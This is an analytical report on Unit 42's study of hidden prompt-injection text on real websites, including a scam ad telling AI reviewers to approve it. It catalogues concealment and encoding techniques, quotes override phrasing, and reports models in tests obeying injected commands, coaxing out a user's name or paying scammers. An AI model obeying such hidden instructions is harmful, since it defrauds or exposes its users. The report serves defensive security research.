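# Unit 42's report on hidden instructions to AI agents found on real websites

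## What the report is and what was known before it

Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* on 3 March 2026. Its authors, Beliz Kaleli, Shehroze Farooqi, Oleksii Starov and Nabeel Mohamed, describe live web pages that carry instructions meant for AI systems, often in text that human visitors cannot see. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection. *Fooling AI Agents* mainly argues that attacks once known mostly from demonstrations are now in use on real sites, some of them fraudulent. One of the pages it describes is a scam advertisement with hidden text telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 had first announced this case in December 2025.

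"In use" here means that someone put the instructions on a page, not that any AI system obeyed them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the advertisement's instructions worked.

### How indirect prompt injection works

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that processes its instructions and its input as one stream of text. Suppose a person asks the assistant in a web browser to summarise a recipe. The page's author has added a sentence in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads the page to end its answer with a remark about sheep. The assistant's software extracts the page's text regardless of colour, so it includes the white sentence. It then combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text into one input, from which the model generates its answer. The model may treat the white sentence as part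 of the material to summarise, or it may follow it and end the summary with a remark about sheep. The user, who never saw the sentence, would not know why the remark was there.

The weakness, as Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, is that many applications put trusted instructions and third-party text into a single context with no reliable way to keep them distinct. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, exploits a similar confusion. The attacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a surname. Programmers can prevent this by passing the surname to the database separately, as data that it will never execute. Language models have no equivalent that works every time. Developers train newer models to give some instructions priority over others, and Unit 42 credits this training with reducing the known threats "to some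 extent". Unit 42 evidently expects AI agents to read its report, since the web version opens with a directive asking them to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. *What is prompt injection?*, on the Securelist blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes users who persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell them a vehicle for one dollar, a sale the dealership declined to honour. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions on a page that the assistant will read at someone else's request. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and one page can reach the assistants of everyone who visits it.

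The possible harm depends on what the system is allowed to do. An assistant that can only write summaries will at worst write a false one. An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads outside content and can also act, for example by browsing, paying or running commands. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction can spend its user's money or delete files if it has been given the means. *Anatomy of an Indirect Prompt Injection*, by Fogel and Lisichkin (2025) of the company Pillar Security, repeats the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that the danger is greatest where an agent has access to private data, reads content that attackers control and can send information out. The rule fits data theft, but other harms don't require all three conditions. An AI ad reviewer may have no private data and no way to make payments, but a scammer who writes the page it reads can still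 make money from its verdict.

### The demonstrations of 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the attack and showed it working in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their best-known target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions into the code of pages on their own machines, so nothing went onto the public web. One injection told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left the model to work out how to persuade the user. When a tester asked about the next day's weather, the chatbot answered, asked about his plans, learned that he was a journalist and asked whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had a name, it urged him to follow a link that contained the name in scrambled form. Following the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

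They also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known kind of forbidden prompt, but followed such prompts when they appeared in a web page. Whatever filter Microsoft had installed checked only what the user typed.

The team built mock applications to test attacks that needed more capabilities. In one, a model with access to email and an address book forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, a model saved part of the attack to its long-term memory, and the attack affected it again in a later session when the user asked it to recall their last conversation. These applications used prepared content and had no access to real systems. The attack also worked in small examples on GitHub Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool, but was much less effective in larger programs.

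In 2023, Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability, a scheme they adapted from existing catalogues of computer threats. Most of the aims that Unit 42 reported three years later fit these categories. Greshake and colleagues could not show that anyone outside research wanted to cause these harms or would make the effort.

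### The real cases before 2026

Harmless public examples followed within weeks. Lin (2025) reports in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on personal web pages could lead Bing's chatbot to generate false information. Unit 42 describes the real cases before its report as largely "low-impact or anecdotal" and cites examples involving résumés, messages against scraping (the automated copying of web content), website promotion and academic papers.

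Job applicants hide text in résumés in the hope that an AI screening tool will rate them higher. Unit 42 links to a paper from a September 2025 workshop on recommender systems in hiring. The programme of the workshop, RecSys in HR, lists a talk by Arda Akdemir and Joshua Levy on résumé-based injections and defences against them. A proper count came only in May 2026, after Unit 42's report. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1% of them. More than 90% of those injections contained no instructions, only concealed lists of skills or invented experience meant to be read as part of the résumé. If only instructions count as indirect prompt injection, the share falls to roughly one résumé in a thousand, or less. Most of these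 applicants were using an older trick. Before language models existed, some applicants reportedly added the name of a prestigious school in invisible type.

Unit 42 cites the Kaspersky survey on Securelist for the messages against scraping. Vumetric's *Who uses LLM prompt injection attacks IRL* covered the survey in August 2024. Kaspersky's researchers searched the web and the company's own collections of scam pages and emails for stock phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They gathered just under a thousand pages. Those they judged to be injections came from job seekers, advertisers, protesters and people taunting suspected bots on social media. One protester, a Brazilian artist, forbade AI systems to use the work on the site and demanded that they insert a random word after every real one and translate every other sentence into French. Unlike the job seekers, the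 protesters mostly left their text in plain view, and Securelist's author suspects that they were writing for human visitors. The researchers found no scam page or spam email that used the technique for a malicious purpose. But they had excluded encoded and image-based injections as too hard to detect, so this finding covers only attackers who didn't disguise their wording.

Hidden prompts that promote websites come closer to fraud. Fogel and Lisichkin crawled the web in 2025 and found a page whose code opened with a hidden comment, in English and Swedish, asking AI ranking systems to put the page at the top of searches for live betting odds. They thought it more plausible than most of the prompts they found because it addressed the task a ranking system would be doing. A more typical prompt addressed several chatbots by name and made absurd demands, such as calculating pi to an impossible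 number of places. They expected very few of the prompts to work against a well-configured system, but they based this on analysing the texts and did not test them on models. Ordinary companies were hiding prompts too. In February 2026, a month before Unit 42's report, Microsoft identified 31 companies that had put hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant themselves in the memory of AI assistants, according to Search Engine Journal.

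The academic papers drew the most attention. On 1 July 2025 the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported hidden prompts in preprints, papers that authors post online before formal review. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* (2025), the story that Unit 42 cites. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes Nikkei's count of 17 papers. Lin repeated the search on 7 July and found 18, all on arXiv and none on four other preprint servers. Ten of the 18 just demanded a positive review. Three gave the reviewer an outline that listed the paper's outstanding strengths and a few trivial weaknesses. Some wording was almost identical across papers, and Lin thinks this suggests that authors were copying one another.

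One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this, since a trap would work without asking for praise. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, later hid neutral instructions in submitted papers that make a model use telltale phrases in its review, as The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports.

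The authors' own prompts probably achieved little. Collu and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tried one, and the model still listed the paper's negatives. The review was favourable, but the model had also praised the paper without the prompt. This was a single simple test, and better-made text can do more. Lin cites an experiment in which injected content raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

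### What Unit 42 claims to add

Unit 42 presents the scam advertisement as, to its knowledge, the first reported detection of a malicious injection built to get past an AI ad reviewer. It also lists "previously undocumented attacker intents", meaning what attackers want the AI to do. These are evading ad review, promoting a phishing site that imitates a betting platform, destroying data, causing denial of service, making unauthorized transactions, leaking sensitive information, and leaking system prompts (the developer's confidential instructions to the model). The report contains an example page for each except leaking system prompts.

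"Previously undocumented" is too strong for at least one item. Kaspersky's survey had already recorded a page with a command to erase an entire computer. The survey's author took it for a joke because no sensible operator would give a web-reading model that much power. The phishing page also closely resembles the betting-odds page that Fogel and Lisichkin published seven months earlier, though as far as they say, theirs did not imitate another company. The work Unit 42 cites contains no earlier example like the ad-review case.

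Unit 42 also classifies the attacks, listing 22 techniques that it says attackers used in the wild. The classification separates what attackers want from how they construct the text, which it divides into delivery methods (how the instruction is placed in a page and, usually, hidden from human readers) and jailbreak methods (how it is worded or encoded so that filters miss it or the model accepts it). Unit 42 describes the classification as based on its own detections, but its account of delivery methods also draws on other researchers' demonstrations. It includes HashJack, which hides instructions at the end of a link, without connecting it to any page Unit 42 found, so some entries may not have appeared on a live site.

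The report relies on what Unit 42 calls telemetry, which is data that a security company collects from its own products and scans and that outsiders cannot inspect. Unit 42 does not state how many pages it scanned, how many it flagged or over what period, so a percentage in the report could be based on a few dozen pages or many thousands. It also does not explain how it confirmed that a flagged text was a genuine attempt at prompt injection. That gap is serious because text about prompt injection looks much like a real attempt. When Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 suspicious phrases, they got 27,860 matches and confirmed only 12,075 of them after review. The rest included tutorials, code samples and news articles on the subject. Google did name the source for its own sweep of the web, a repository of two to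 three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against the threat. The summary at the head of the report names four of its products, right after saying that defenders need "proactive, web-scale capabilities" to detect such pages. Security companies commonly publish research this way, and the commercial interest is no reason to think the pages are invented. But it is a reason to discount words like "weaponized" and to put less weight on the totals, which only the company can check, than on the individual cases, for which Unit 42 published screenshots and a list of 16 addresses that other researchers can examine.

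## The scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer

The page that Unit 42 describes in most detail sells "military glasses". Its address labels it an advertorial, an advertisement written to look like an article. It offers a fake special discount and ends with fake customer comments. Clicking the discount button brings up a "Buy Now" button, which leads to a checkout on a different site.

The page's code also contains text that visitors never see. In it, the attacker tells an AI ad checker that new system instructions have replaced its old ones and that a compliance team has already validated the ad, then repeats the word "approved" several times. The attacker wants the checker to approve a scam it would otherwise reject. Academics who hid prompts in their papers similarly wanted favorable reviews from AI peer reviewers, but a scam ad can also cost people money.

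### What an ad reviewer reads

Large advertising platforms check ads before showing them. Google's check starts automatically when an advertiser creates or edits an ad. According to Google's *List of ad policies*, it covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and the landing page that opens when someone clicks. An ad that fails cannot appear anywhere. Google's AI removes some violations on its own and sends cases that need more context to trained staff, whose decisions help train later models. Meta's review relies mainly on automated tools, usually takes less than 24 hours and may include the landing page, according to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*.

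The scammer's hidden text can only matter if the landing page's contents reach a language model. According to Google's *Destination requirements*, Google uses a crawler called AdsBot to review destination pages, but its policy pages don't describe what happens to a page after that. The software might give a model the page's source code, only the text extracted from that code, or a screenshot. The hidden text would appear in the source code and often in the extracted text, but usually not in a screenshot.

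Ad platforms use language models in ad review. Google credits Gemini, its family of language models, with much of its enforcement in 2025, when it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads. By the end of that year, Gemini was reviewing most Responsive Search Ads, a common text format, the moment advertisers created them, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Microsoft's documentation for Monetize, its platform for publishers that sell ad space, describes two ad quality models that use language models and neural networks to filter out misleading ads. Search Engine Land reports that Microsoft Advertising also uses language models to explain to human reviewers why the system flagged an ad.

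Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) is vaguer, describing "more advanced AI systems" for enforcing the company's rules without naming language models or discussing ads in particular. In early tests, these systems detected a fake sporting-goods shop from its combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious address. TikTok was piloting language models in 2025, also for moderation in general, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*.

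So the kind of AI reviewer the scammer was targeting plausibly exists. But these systems also consider information that a sentence hidden in a landing page can't change. Google's models use the age of the advertiser's account and the pattern of its campaigns, and Google (2025) lists user complaints, consumer reviews and regulators' warnings among its sources.

### The 22 techniques

Unit 42 doesn't number its 22 techniques, but its headings and bullet points list ten delivery methods and twelve jailbreak methods. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, also counts ten delivery methods.

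| Kind | Techniques | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery: visual concealment | zero size, off-screen position, suppressed display, transparency, text matching its background | 5 |
| Delivery: obfuscation in markup | text inside an image's code, text inside HTML attributes | 2 |
| Delivery: script | text assembled after the page loads | 1 |
| Delivery: URL manipulation | text at the end of a link | 1 |
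| Delivery: visible text | ordinary text on the page | 1 |
| Jailbreak: disguised characters | invisible characters, look-alike letters, split commands, garbled text, reversed text direction | 5 |
| Jailbreak: encoding | HTML character codes, Base64 and similar schemes, URL encoding, nested encoding | 4 |
| Jailbreak: meaning | several languages, data syntax, social engineering | 3 |

Unit 42 illustrates 20 of the 22 techniques with screenshots that seem to come from the glasses page, judging by their approval messages and numbered layers. The other two are visible text, which Unit 42 found on other sites, and URL manipulation. The classification is therefore largely a list of what one scammer tried, and its length is weak evidence of how varied such attacks are across the web.

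The scammer hid text visually by matching it to its background, like the white sentence on the recipe page, by setting font sizes to zero, and by moving text thousands of pixels off the edge of the screen. Software that extracts the words may pass them to a model without the style information that shows they are invisible. A person can't see these words, and a security tool that checks a page by its appearance misses them too. Phishing emails use the same tricks. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes one in which attackers hid junk characters among the visible words by moving the characters 9,999 pixels out of view, the same distance as on the glasses page.

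Obfuscation in markup puts the instruction in parts of the code that browsers don't display as text. The scammer put some copies in HTML attributes, which hold settings and data for scripts, and others in the code of an image, inside a section marked as plain character data. Conventional software wouldn't normally treat either as a message, but a model that receives the raw source reads both. In the survey reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, about 70% of the injections were in parts of the HTML that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

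The scammer also had a script build some of the text after the page loaded. The source contains this text only as a string in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. After a delay, the script decodes the string and inserts the result off-screen. A scanner that reads only the source finds no plain instruction, and one that runs the script may finish before the delay ends. An AI agent that stays on the page in a real browser could still receive the decoded text. The script also draws hidden words as an image, which a system could read with character recognition.

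Visible text is the simplest method. On other sites, Unit 42 found instructions in page footers, where a person who notices them is likely to take them for small print. A tool that searches for concealed text would miss them.

Nine of the twelve jailbreak methods disguise the characters of the instruction. Simple filters search for fixed phrases, such as "ignore earlier instructions". A phrase no longer matches if someone puts invisible characters between its letters or replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Unit 42 has a separate article on look-alike letters whose title appears normal but contains Greek and Cyrillic characters. A command split across several page elements gets past a filter that checks each element alone, and the software that extracts the text later joins the pieces. Another method uses a control character to reverse the direction of the displayed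 text, so a person would see nonsense while the stored text still contains the instruction. A language model can often still read the disguised instruction because it has learned from a vast amount of imperfect text and doesn't depend on exact matches.

The four encoding methods write letters as numeric codes or in schemes such as Base64. In the most elaborate method, the attacker encodes the text twice, so a filter must decode it more than once. Browsers and text extractors automatically convert some of these codes back into ordinary letters. The model must decode the others itself. Capable models can often do this for short strings, but they may not follow the instructions they decode.

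The other three methods rely on the meaning of the text. The scammer repeated the command in languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, in case a filter recognised only the English version. Another copy uses the syntax of JSON, a text format programs use to exchange named pieces of data. It contains closing brackets followed by an invented field that marks the ad as having passed validation. If the reviewer's software pastes the page into a JSON structure, the brackets may make the false result look like part of the system's own records. The third method, social engineering, is the story about the compliance team. It contains nothing to decode, so a filter or the model would have to judge whether the story is true, and the model probably has no compliance team to ask.

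### A technique without an attack

Unit 42's only example of URL manipulation is HashJack, a demonstration by Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks, another security company. A web address can end with a # sign and some text, called a fragment, which normally tells the browser where on the page to scroll. Browsers don't send the fragment to the website, so neither the site's server nor a filter on the network can inspect it. Simonovich (2025) reports in *HashJack* that some AI browsers nevertheless passed the whole address to their assistant. An attacker could add instructions after the # sign in a link to a genuine bank's website and send the link to a victim. The victim's assistant would then read the instructions, even though nobody had tampered with the page.

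Simonovich tested this on demonstration sites. Instructions in the fragment changed the answers of Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Only Comet also sent the user's data to an attacker's address in the background. The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. By the time he published in November 2025, Microsoft and Perplexity had fixed the problem, and Google had classified the behaviour as intended.

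None of this shows an attacker using the technique. Scanning web pages would be a poor way to catch one, since the instruction exists only in the link. Unless Unit 42 has an unpublished case, the evidence supports only 21 of the 22 techniques being used in the wild.

### Why one page carries 24 attempts

Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the glasses page. The news item *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* mistakenly describes these as 24 separate techniques, but Unit 42 lists only 22 techniques in its whole report.

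Repeating the instruction made sense because the scammer, as an outsider, couldn't know how a reviewer prepares a page for its model. Some text extractors discard elements that the page has set not to display but keep transparent ones. A system that works from source code would pick up text in HTML attributes, which most extractors ignore. Filters also vary in what they catch, and Unit 42 points out that one copy getting past them may be enough to reach the AI agent.

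Any one attempt is also unlikely to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which two common strategies, overriding the system's rules and embedding the instruction in legitimate-looking content, each succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. If 24 attempts each had that chance and were independent, at least one would succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.966²⁴), which shows why an attacker might find repetition attractive. The true benefit must be smaller, because the copies are far from independent. They contain the same request, and a single model may read many of them together. If it detects that one is a trick, it will probably treat the rest as suspect.

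Repetition also makes the page easier to catch, since a scanner needs to recognise only one copy. The scammer did not seem worried about this, and even labelled the methods in the code, starting with "Layer 1: font-size 0 basic injection". A model given the raw source might also read that label, which identifies the next sentence as an injection. The labels suggest that the scammer was working through a list of known tricks. This was probably not a careful experiment, because every layer was on the same page and an approval would not show which one had worked.

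### Whether the bypass worked

Unit 42's heading calls the case the first real-world "AI Ad Review Bypass". In the text below it, Unit 42 describes the attack as "designed to bypass" a review system and adds that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. The news item that miscounted the techniques, apparently relying on the heading, also called the page the first documented case of prompt injection defeating a commercial AI moderation system, although nobody has documented such a defeat.

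Unit 42 doesn't name a platform that received the ad, and it reports no test of the hidden text on any model. Even an approval would be weak evidence that the hidden text worked, because scam ads also get through without any injection. Meta warns advertisers that its review may not detect every violation. Google says it caught over 99% of violating ads before they ran, but PPC Land describes the figure as a share of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. That leaves up to about 83 million that ran before Google caught them, and it excludes any that Google never caught. To show that the hidden text made the difference, someone would have to submit the same page with and without it and compare the decisions, or obtain the platform's records of how it reached its decision.

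Scammers already get past review by cloaking, in which a site shows the platform's reviewer a harmless page and shows customers the real one. Meta has sued a Vietnam-based advertiser over the practice and is investing in AI to detect it. With a hidden prompt, the reviewer and the customer can receive the same page, so the scammer doesn't need to recognise the reviewer's visit. But the prompt stays in the page's code as evidence for anyone who inspects it. Meta's rules forbid techniques that disguise a landing page to get around review, so a platform that found the hidden approval messages could probably reject the ad for those alone.

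## The twelve other cases and how their severity was judged

After the scam advertisement, Unit 42 presents twelve numbered cases from other sites and rates the severity of each. It bases the ratings on what an AI system would do if it followed the instructions.

The scale has four levels. Low severity covers text that wastes a system's resources or spoils its output without lasting harm, and Unit 42 describes the intent behind it as "playful, protective or non-malicious". Medium severity covers attempts to bias a system's judgement on non-financial matters, such as making a hiring tool favour a candidate. High severity covers attempts at direct financial gain and the delivery of scams or phishing, and Unit 42 calls the intent "malicious and predatory". Critical severity covers attacks on the underlying infrastructure, the model's core integrity or private data on a large scale. The damage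 could include permanent data loss or a complete leak of the system's confidential instructions.

| Case | What the text asks an AI system to do | Delivery method | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat a fake betting site as the official one | visible text | high |
| 2 | Delete its database | suppressed display | critical |
| 3 | Sign the user up for a paid plan | script | high |
| 4 | Erase all files and overload the computer | suppressed display | critical |
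| 5 | Make a donation | HTML attributes | high |
| 6 | Buy running shoes | off-screen position | high |
| 7 | Send $5,000 by PayPal | suppressed display | high |
| 8 | Reveal a company's contact data | visible text | critical |
| 9 | Call a job candidate extremely qualified | transparency, off-screen position | medium |
| 10 | Produce irrelevant output | transparency, zero size | low |
| 11 | Print "cabbage" five million times | suppressed display | low |
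| 12 | Write only praise of a spa | zero size, text matching its background | medium |

Eight of the twelve cases are in the top two severity levels. Unit 42 also labels the wording of all twelve as social engineering. The label fits the running-shoe page, which presents the purchase as an urgent step in a test. It fits the cabbage request less well, which just tells the model to drop its earlier instructions and gives no reason. Unit 42 seems to apply the label to almost any instruction in plain language, so it's a poor guide to how persuasive a text is.

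The delivery labels are also imprecise. Unit 42 classifies cases 2 and 7 as suppressed display, but its screenshots show HTML comments, which browsers never display, whatever the style settings. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April 2026 report for the security company Forcepoint, also describes case 7 as a comment. The difference matters because many text extractors discard comments, so a system that uses such an extractor would never receive the instruction.

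### What the texts would need in order to work

The phishing page that imitates a betting platform offers visitors a deposit bonus, and text in its footer presents it as the platform's official site in India and the only source to trust. If someone asks an AI assistant for the platform's real address, the assistant might repeat this as fact, and the user may then hand over a password or a deposit. The attack doesn't require the assistant to have access to money or files.

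The "delete your database" comment is a single line in a page's code. It could destroy data only if it reached an AI system that reads the raw source, is connected to a database and has permission to delete it. The model would also have to treat a stranger's bare command as part of its task. Unit 42 says only that data loss could follow if a "privileged agent" carried out the command. Such agents are more plausible now than in 2024, when Kaspersky's researcher dismissed a similar command as a joke. Sewani points out that coding assistants with access to a terminal may read web pages while researching a task.

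Case 7 involves two sites. The comment tells the reader to open a PayPal link, send $5,000 and confirm the purchase. Sewani takes the exact amount, link and steps as a sign that the author intended immediate use. But anyone can write exact instructions quickly, and the sum makes success unlikely, because an agent would need access to that much money and the ability to make a large payment without its user's approval.

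The cabbage request needs no special permissions. A model that followed it would produce a very long answer, and whoever runs the model would pay for the computing. But most services limit the length of an answer, which would cut it off long before five million words.

### Why a one-line comment outranks a scam

Unit 42 rates the database comment critical but the betting site only high. It also rates the scam advertisement high, despite its 24 hidden attempts and working checkout page. The ratings reflect the harm that would follow if a system obeyed, regardless of how likely it is to obey. Someone could therefore move a page from low to critical by asking a system to delete a database instead of asking for cabbages, with no more skill and no better chance of success.

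Unit 42 says it made this choice because defenders have "limited defensive visibility" into which ways of building an injection succeed. A company that scans the web can see the text on a page but not what happens inside each assistant that later reads it, so Unit 42 couldn't measure success in the wild. It could still have tested the texts on a few models in an isolated system, as another company did four months later, or listed the permissions each request requires.

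The ratings still help people who build agents decide which permissions to withhold, because they rank the damage an agent could do if it obeyed the hidden instructions. Someone whose agent can't reach a database can worry less about case 2, whatever its rating. The ratings also don't depend on how well any particular model resists, so they won't go out of date with every new release.

A second problem is that the scale combines what an author requests with the motive for requesting it. Unit 42 defines low severity partly by playful or protective intent, but an author who wants to protect a site can request something destructive. Case 4 may be an example. Unit 42 describes the text as an attempt to block AI analysis or data extraction, which sounds like the "benign anti-scraping" on its low level, but rates it critical because its commands would erase the file system and crash the machine.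 The low and medium levels also overlap, since text that keeps bots from processing a site's content counts as low but text that makes an assistant refuse to process a page counts as medium.

Sorting messages by what they request can give a silly one a severe label. Khodayari and colleagues also group their examples by objective, and their data exfiltration group includes a message asking the model to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. On Unit 42's scale, a request for the system prompt would be critical even if the message also asked for a limerick.

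### Who wrote the pages

In its summary, Unit 42 attributes the attacks to "malicious websites", although its low severity level allows for authors who mean no harm. It lists 16 addresses under the heading "Indicators of Compromise", a security term for signs of an attack. One of them is a blog post about designing sites that disabled people can use, and that post contains the cabbage request.

The site's owner, Bailey, explains the text in *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*. He objects to AI companies copying his writing without permission. He had considered using a robots.txt file to ask bots to stay away, and blocking scrapers by network address, but expected both to fail. He wanted to put the request at the end of every post to make scraping expensive and perhaps "even crash" a model that processed the page. He doubted that this would work, and felt guilty about the environmental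 impact if it did.

Bailey wanted to hide the text from assistive technology as well as from sight, so it wouldn't bother people who use screen readers. The code reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* contains the setting that does this. Bailey's essay gives the number of cabbages as one hundred thousand. Bell, who recommended the idea to readers of the web development site Piccalilli, quotes it as five million, which is the figure Unit 42 found.

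Unit 42's low rating fits this account, but its decision to list the post is harder to defend, because a security product that blocked everything on the list would block an essay on accessibility. Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such information to protect their customers quickly. The list also includes one address that appears in none of the cases, so outsiders can't tell what Unit 42 found there.

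No comparable explanation is known for the database comment or the running-shoe page, and the wording alone doesn't reveal a motive. In case 7, the PayPal link has the same name as one of the two sites. That suggests the payee and the site are connected, but it doesn't show whether the author expected anyone to pay. In case 3, the text lists the paid plan's request limits and features, as a sales page would, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether the service is real. The text in case 8, which Unit 42 rates critical, is part of a copyright notice at the foot of what looks like a personal site.

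In March, Unit 42 did not sort the web pages by origin, though it later did so for malware that involves AI. Its August 2026 analysis covered 405 malware samples, a few of which involved AI only by borrowing an AI brand. The great majority were proof-of-concept code, security tests or submissions from researchers, and only 12 had appeared on computers that the company's endpoint software protects.

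### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Sewani found his ten pages by searching Forcepoint's telemetry for stock phrases used to tell a model to ignore its instructions or to address any language model reading the page. At least one of the sites, the one with the $5,000 PayPal request, is also in Unit 42's report. A donation request hidden in another page's metadata closely resembles case 5. The remaining texts include requests for a secret API key (a password that one program uses to access another), a visit to a site's administration page, and a summary that credits the site's author and repeats the word "cows".

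Sewani treats everyone who wrote these pages as an attacker, and several of his interpretations go beyond the texts. The page that asks for an API key also tells AI systems not to analyse its code or reveal "the flag". Sewani sees this as an attempt to conceal the injection, but "flag" is also the usual name for the secret that players look for in hacking competitions, so the page could be a puzzle whose author didn't want AI to solve it. Another page has a Unix deletion command in plain view. Sewani suggests, based on the folder name in the command, that it targets backups, but it would delete nothing on a computer without a folder of that name in the right place.

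He calls a third text the most technically sophisticated of the ten. It contains a string that looks like an internal control code from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sewani believes the author invented the string to trick a model into refusing, but Anthropic publishes one that triggers a refusal so that developers can test how their software handles it, as Frichette explains on the security site Hacking the Cloud. If the page uses that string, the author copied it from documentation, and it may well work on Claude. The code around it is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani thinks is camouflage.

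News coverage stated such guesses as fact. One page Sewani describes tells AI systems that the copyright owner has forbidden them to answer questions about the page and that they should write a poem about corn instead. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* attributes this text to hackers. Sewani reports no break-in at the site. If the site's owner wrote the text, the copyright claim may be true.

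Sewani's broadest inference comes from similar wording on different sites. He believes that it points to "organized tooling", and that one hidden paragraph may be a probe for finding vulnerable systems before a more serious attack. Web developers who copy one another would also produce similar wording. *Poisoning the AI well*, a post on the developer blog Go Make Things, credits Bailey with the idea and prints the code for a variant that asks for a sea shanty. The code hides the text with a style class and an attribute that keeps screen readers from reading it aloud. The paragraph that Sewani suspects is hidden the same way. He calls this abuse of accessibility attributes, but Bailey chose this kind of hiding out of consideration for disabled visitors. The paragraph could still have been written with malicious intent. According to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google, whose own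 search also turned up pranks, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Zscaler's two campaigns

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* gave stronger evidence of crime. It describes two campaigns in which scammers hid instructions in their pages and filled the pages with keywords so that people and agents searching for help would find them.

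The first campaign uses a site with fake documentation for a Python library. The site claims that an error will go away once the developer buys a $3 licence key. The scammer put this claim in an off-screen block of text and in JSON-LD, a metadata format that helps search engines interpret a page. Some agents may trust JSON-LD more than ordinary text. The page accepts cards or cryptocurrency and generates a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment. It shows the same payment options to human visitors, so the scam doesn't depend on AI.

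Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each of which points to a similar site. One of these is the running-shoe site from Unit 42's case 6, which also offers payment by card or cryptocurrency. In March, Unit 42 gave it the same high severity rating as four other cases, including the donation request and the PayPal comment. Zscaler could show that it belonged to a series because it examined the related accounts and sites as well as the text.

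The prices also look more calculated than the $5,000 request. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Amit Banker, Zscaler's research director, suspects the scammer keeps most demands between $1 and $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. If he is right, a request for $3 may be more dangerous than one for $5,000, though both would be rated high on Unit 42's scale.

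Zscaler then tested the fake documentation on an agent that could browse and make simulated payments, with no spending limit. It ran the agent with 26 models, and four paid: two of Meta's Llama models (3.3 70B Instruct and 3.2 90B Vision Instruct) and two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash). Zscaler doesn't report testing the page without the hidden text. The visible page also demands payment, so some of the four might have paid anyway.

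The second campaign resembles Unit 42's betting case. A site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contains hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it first for searches such as "DeBank Login". The text also includes a made-up user trust score of 9.9 out of 10 and an instruction not to mention the unusual ending of the site's address.

In Zscaler's tests, none of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the official site to compare it with. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources without the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Zscaler counts these as two failures among 26 models, but only one model failed in each of those two setups. Similarly, an assistant that also finds the real betting platform would probably recognise the imitation in Unit 42's case 1.

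Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", but the payments happened only in its own test system. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet has received larger amounts than the page requests, and Zscaler suspects that this money came from earlier attacks. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless reports financial losses from the two campaigns.

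## How common such pages are and whether models obey them

In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common attacker intent was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Visible text was the most common delivery method (37.8%), ahead of HTML attributes (19.8%) and suppressed display (16.9%). Social engineering made up 85.2% of the jailbreak methods, and 75.8% of the pages contained a single injection.

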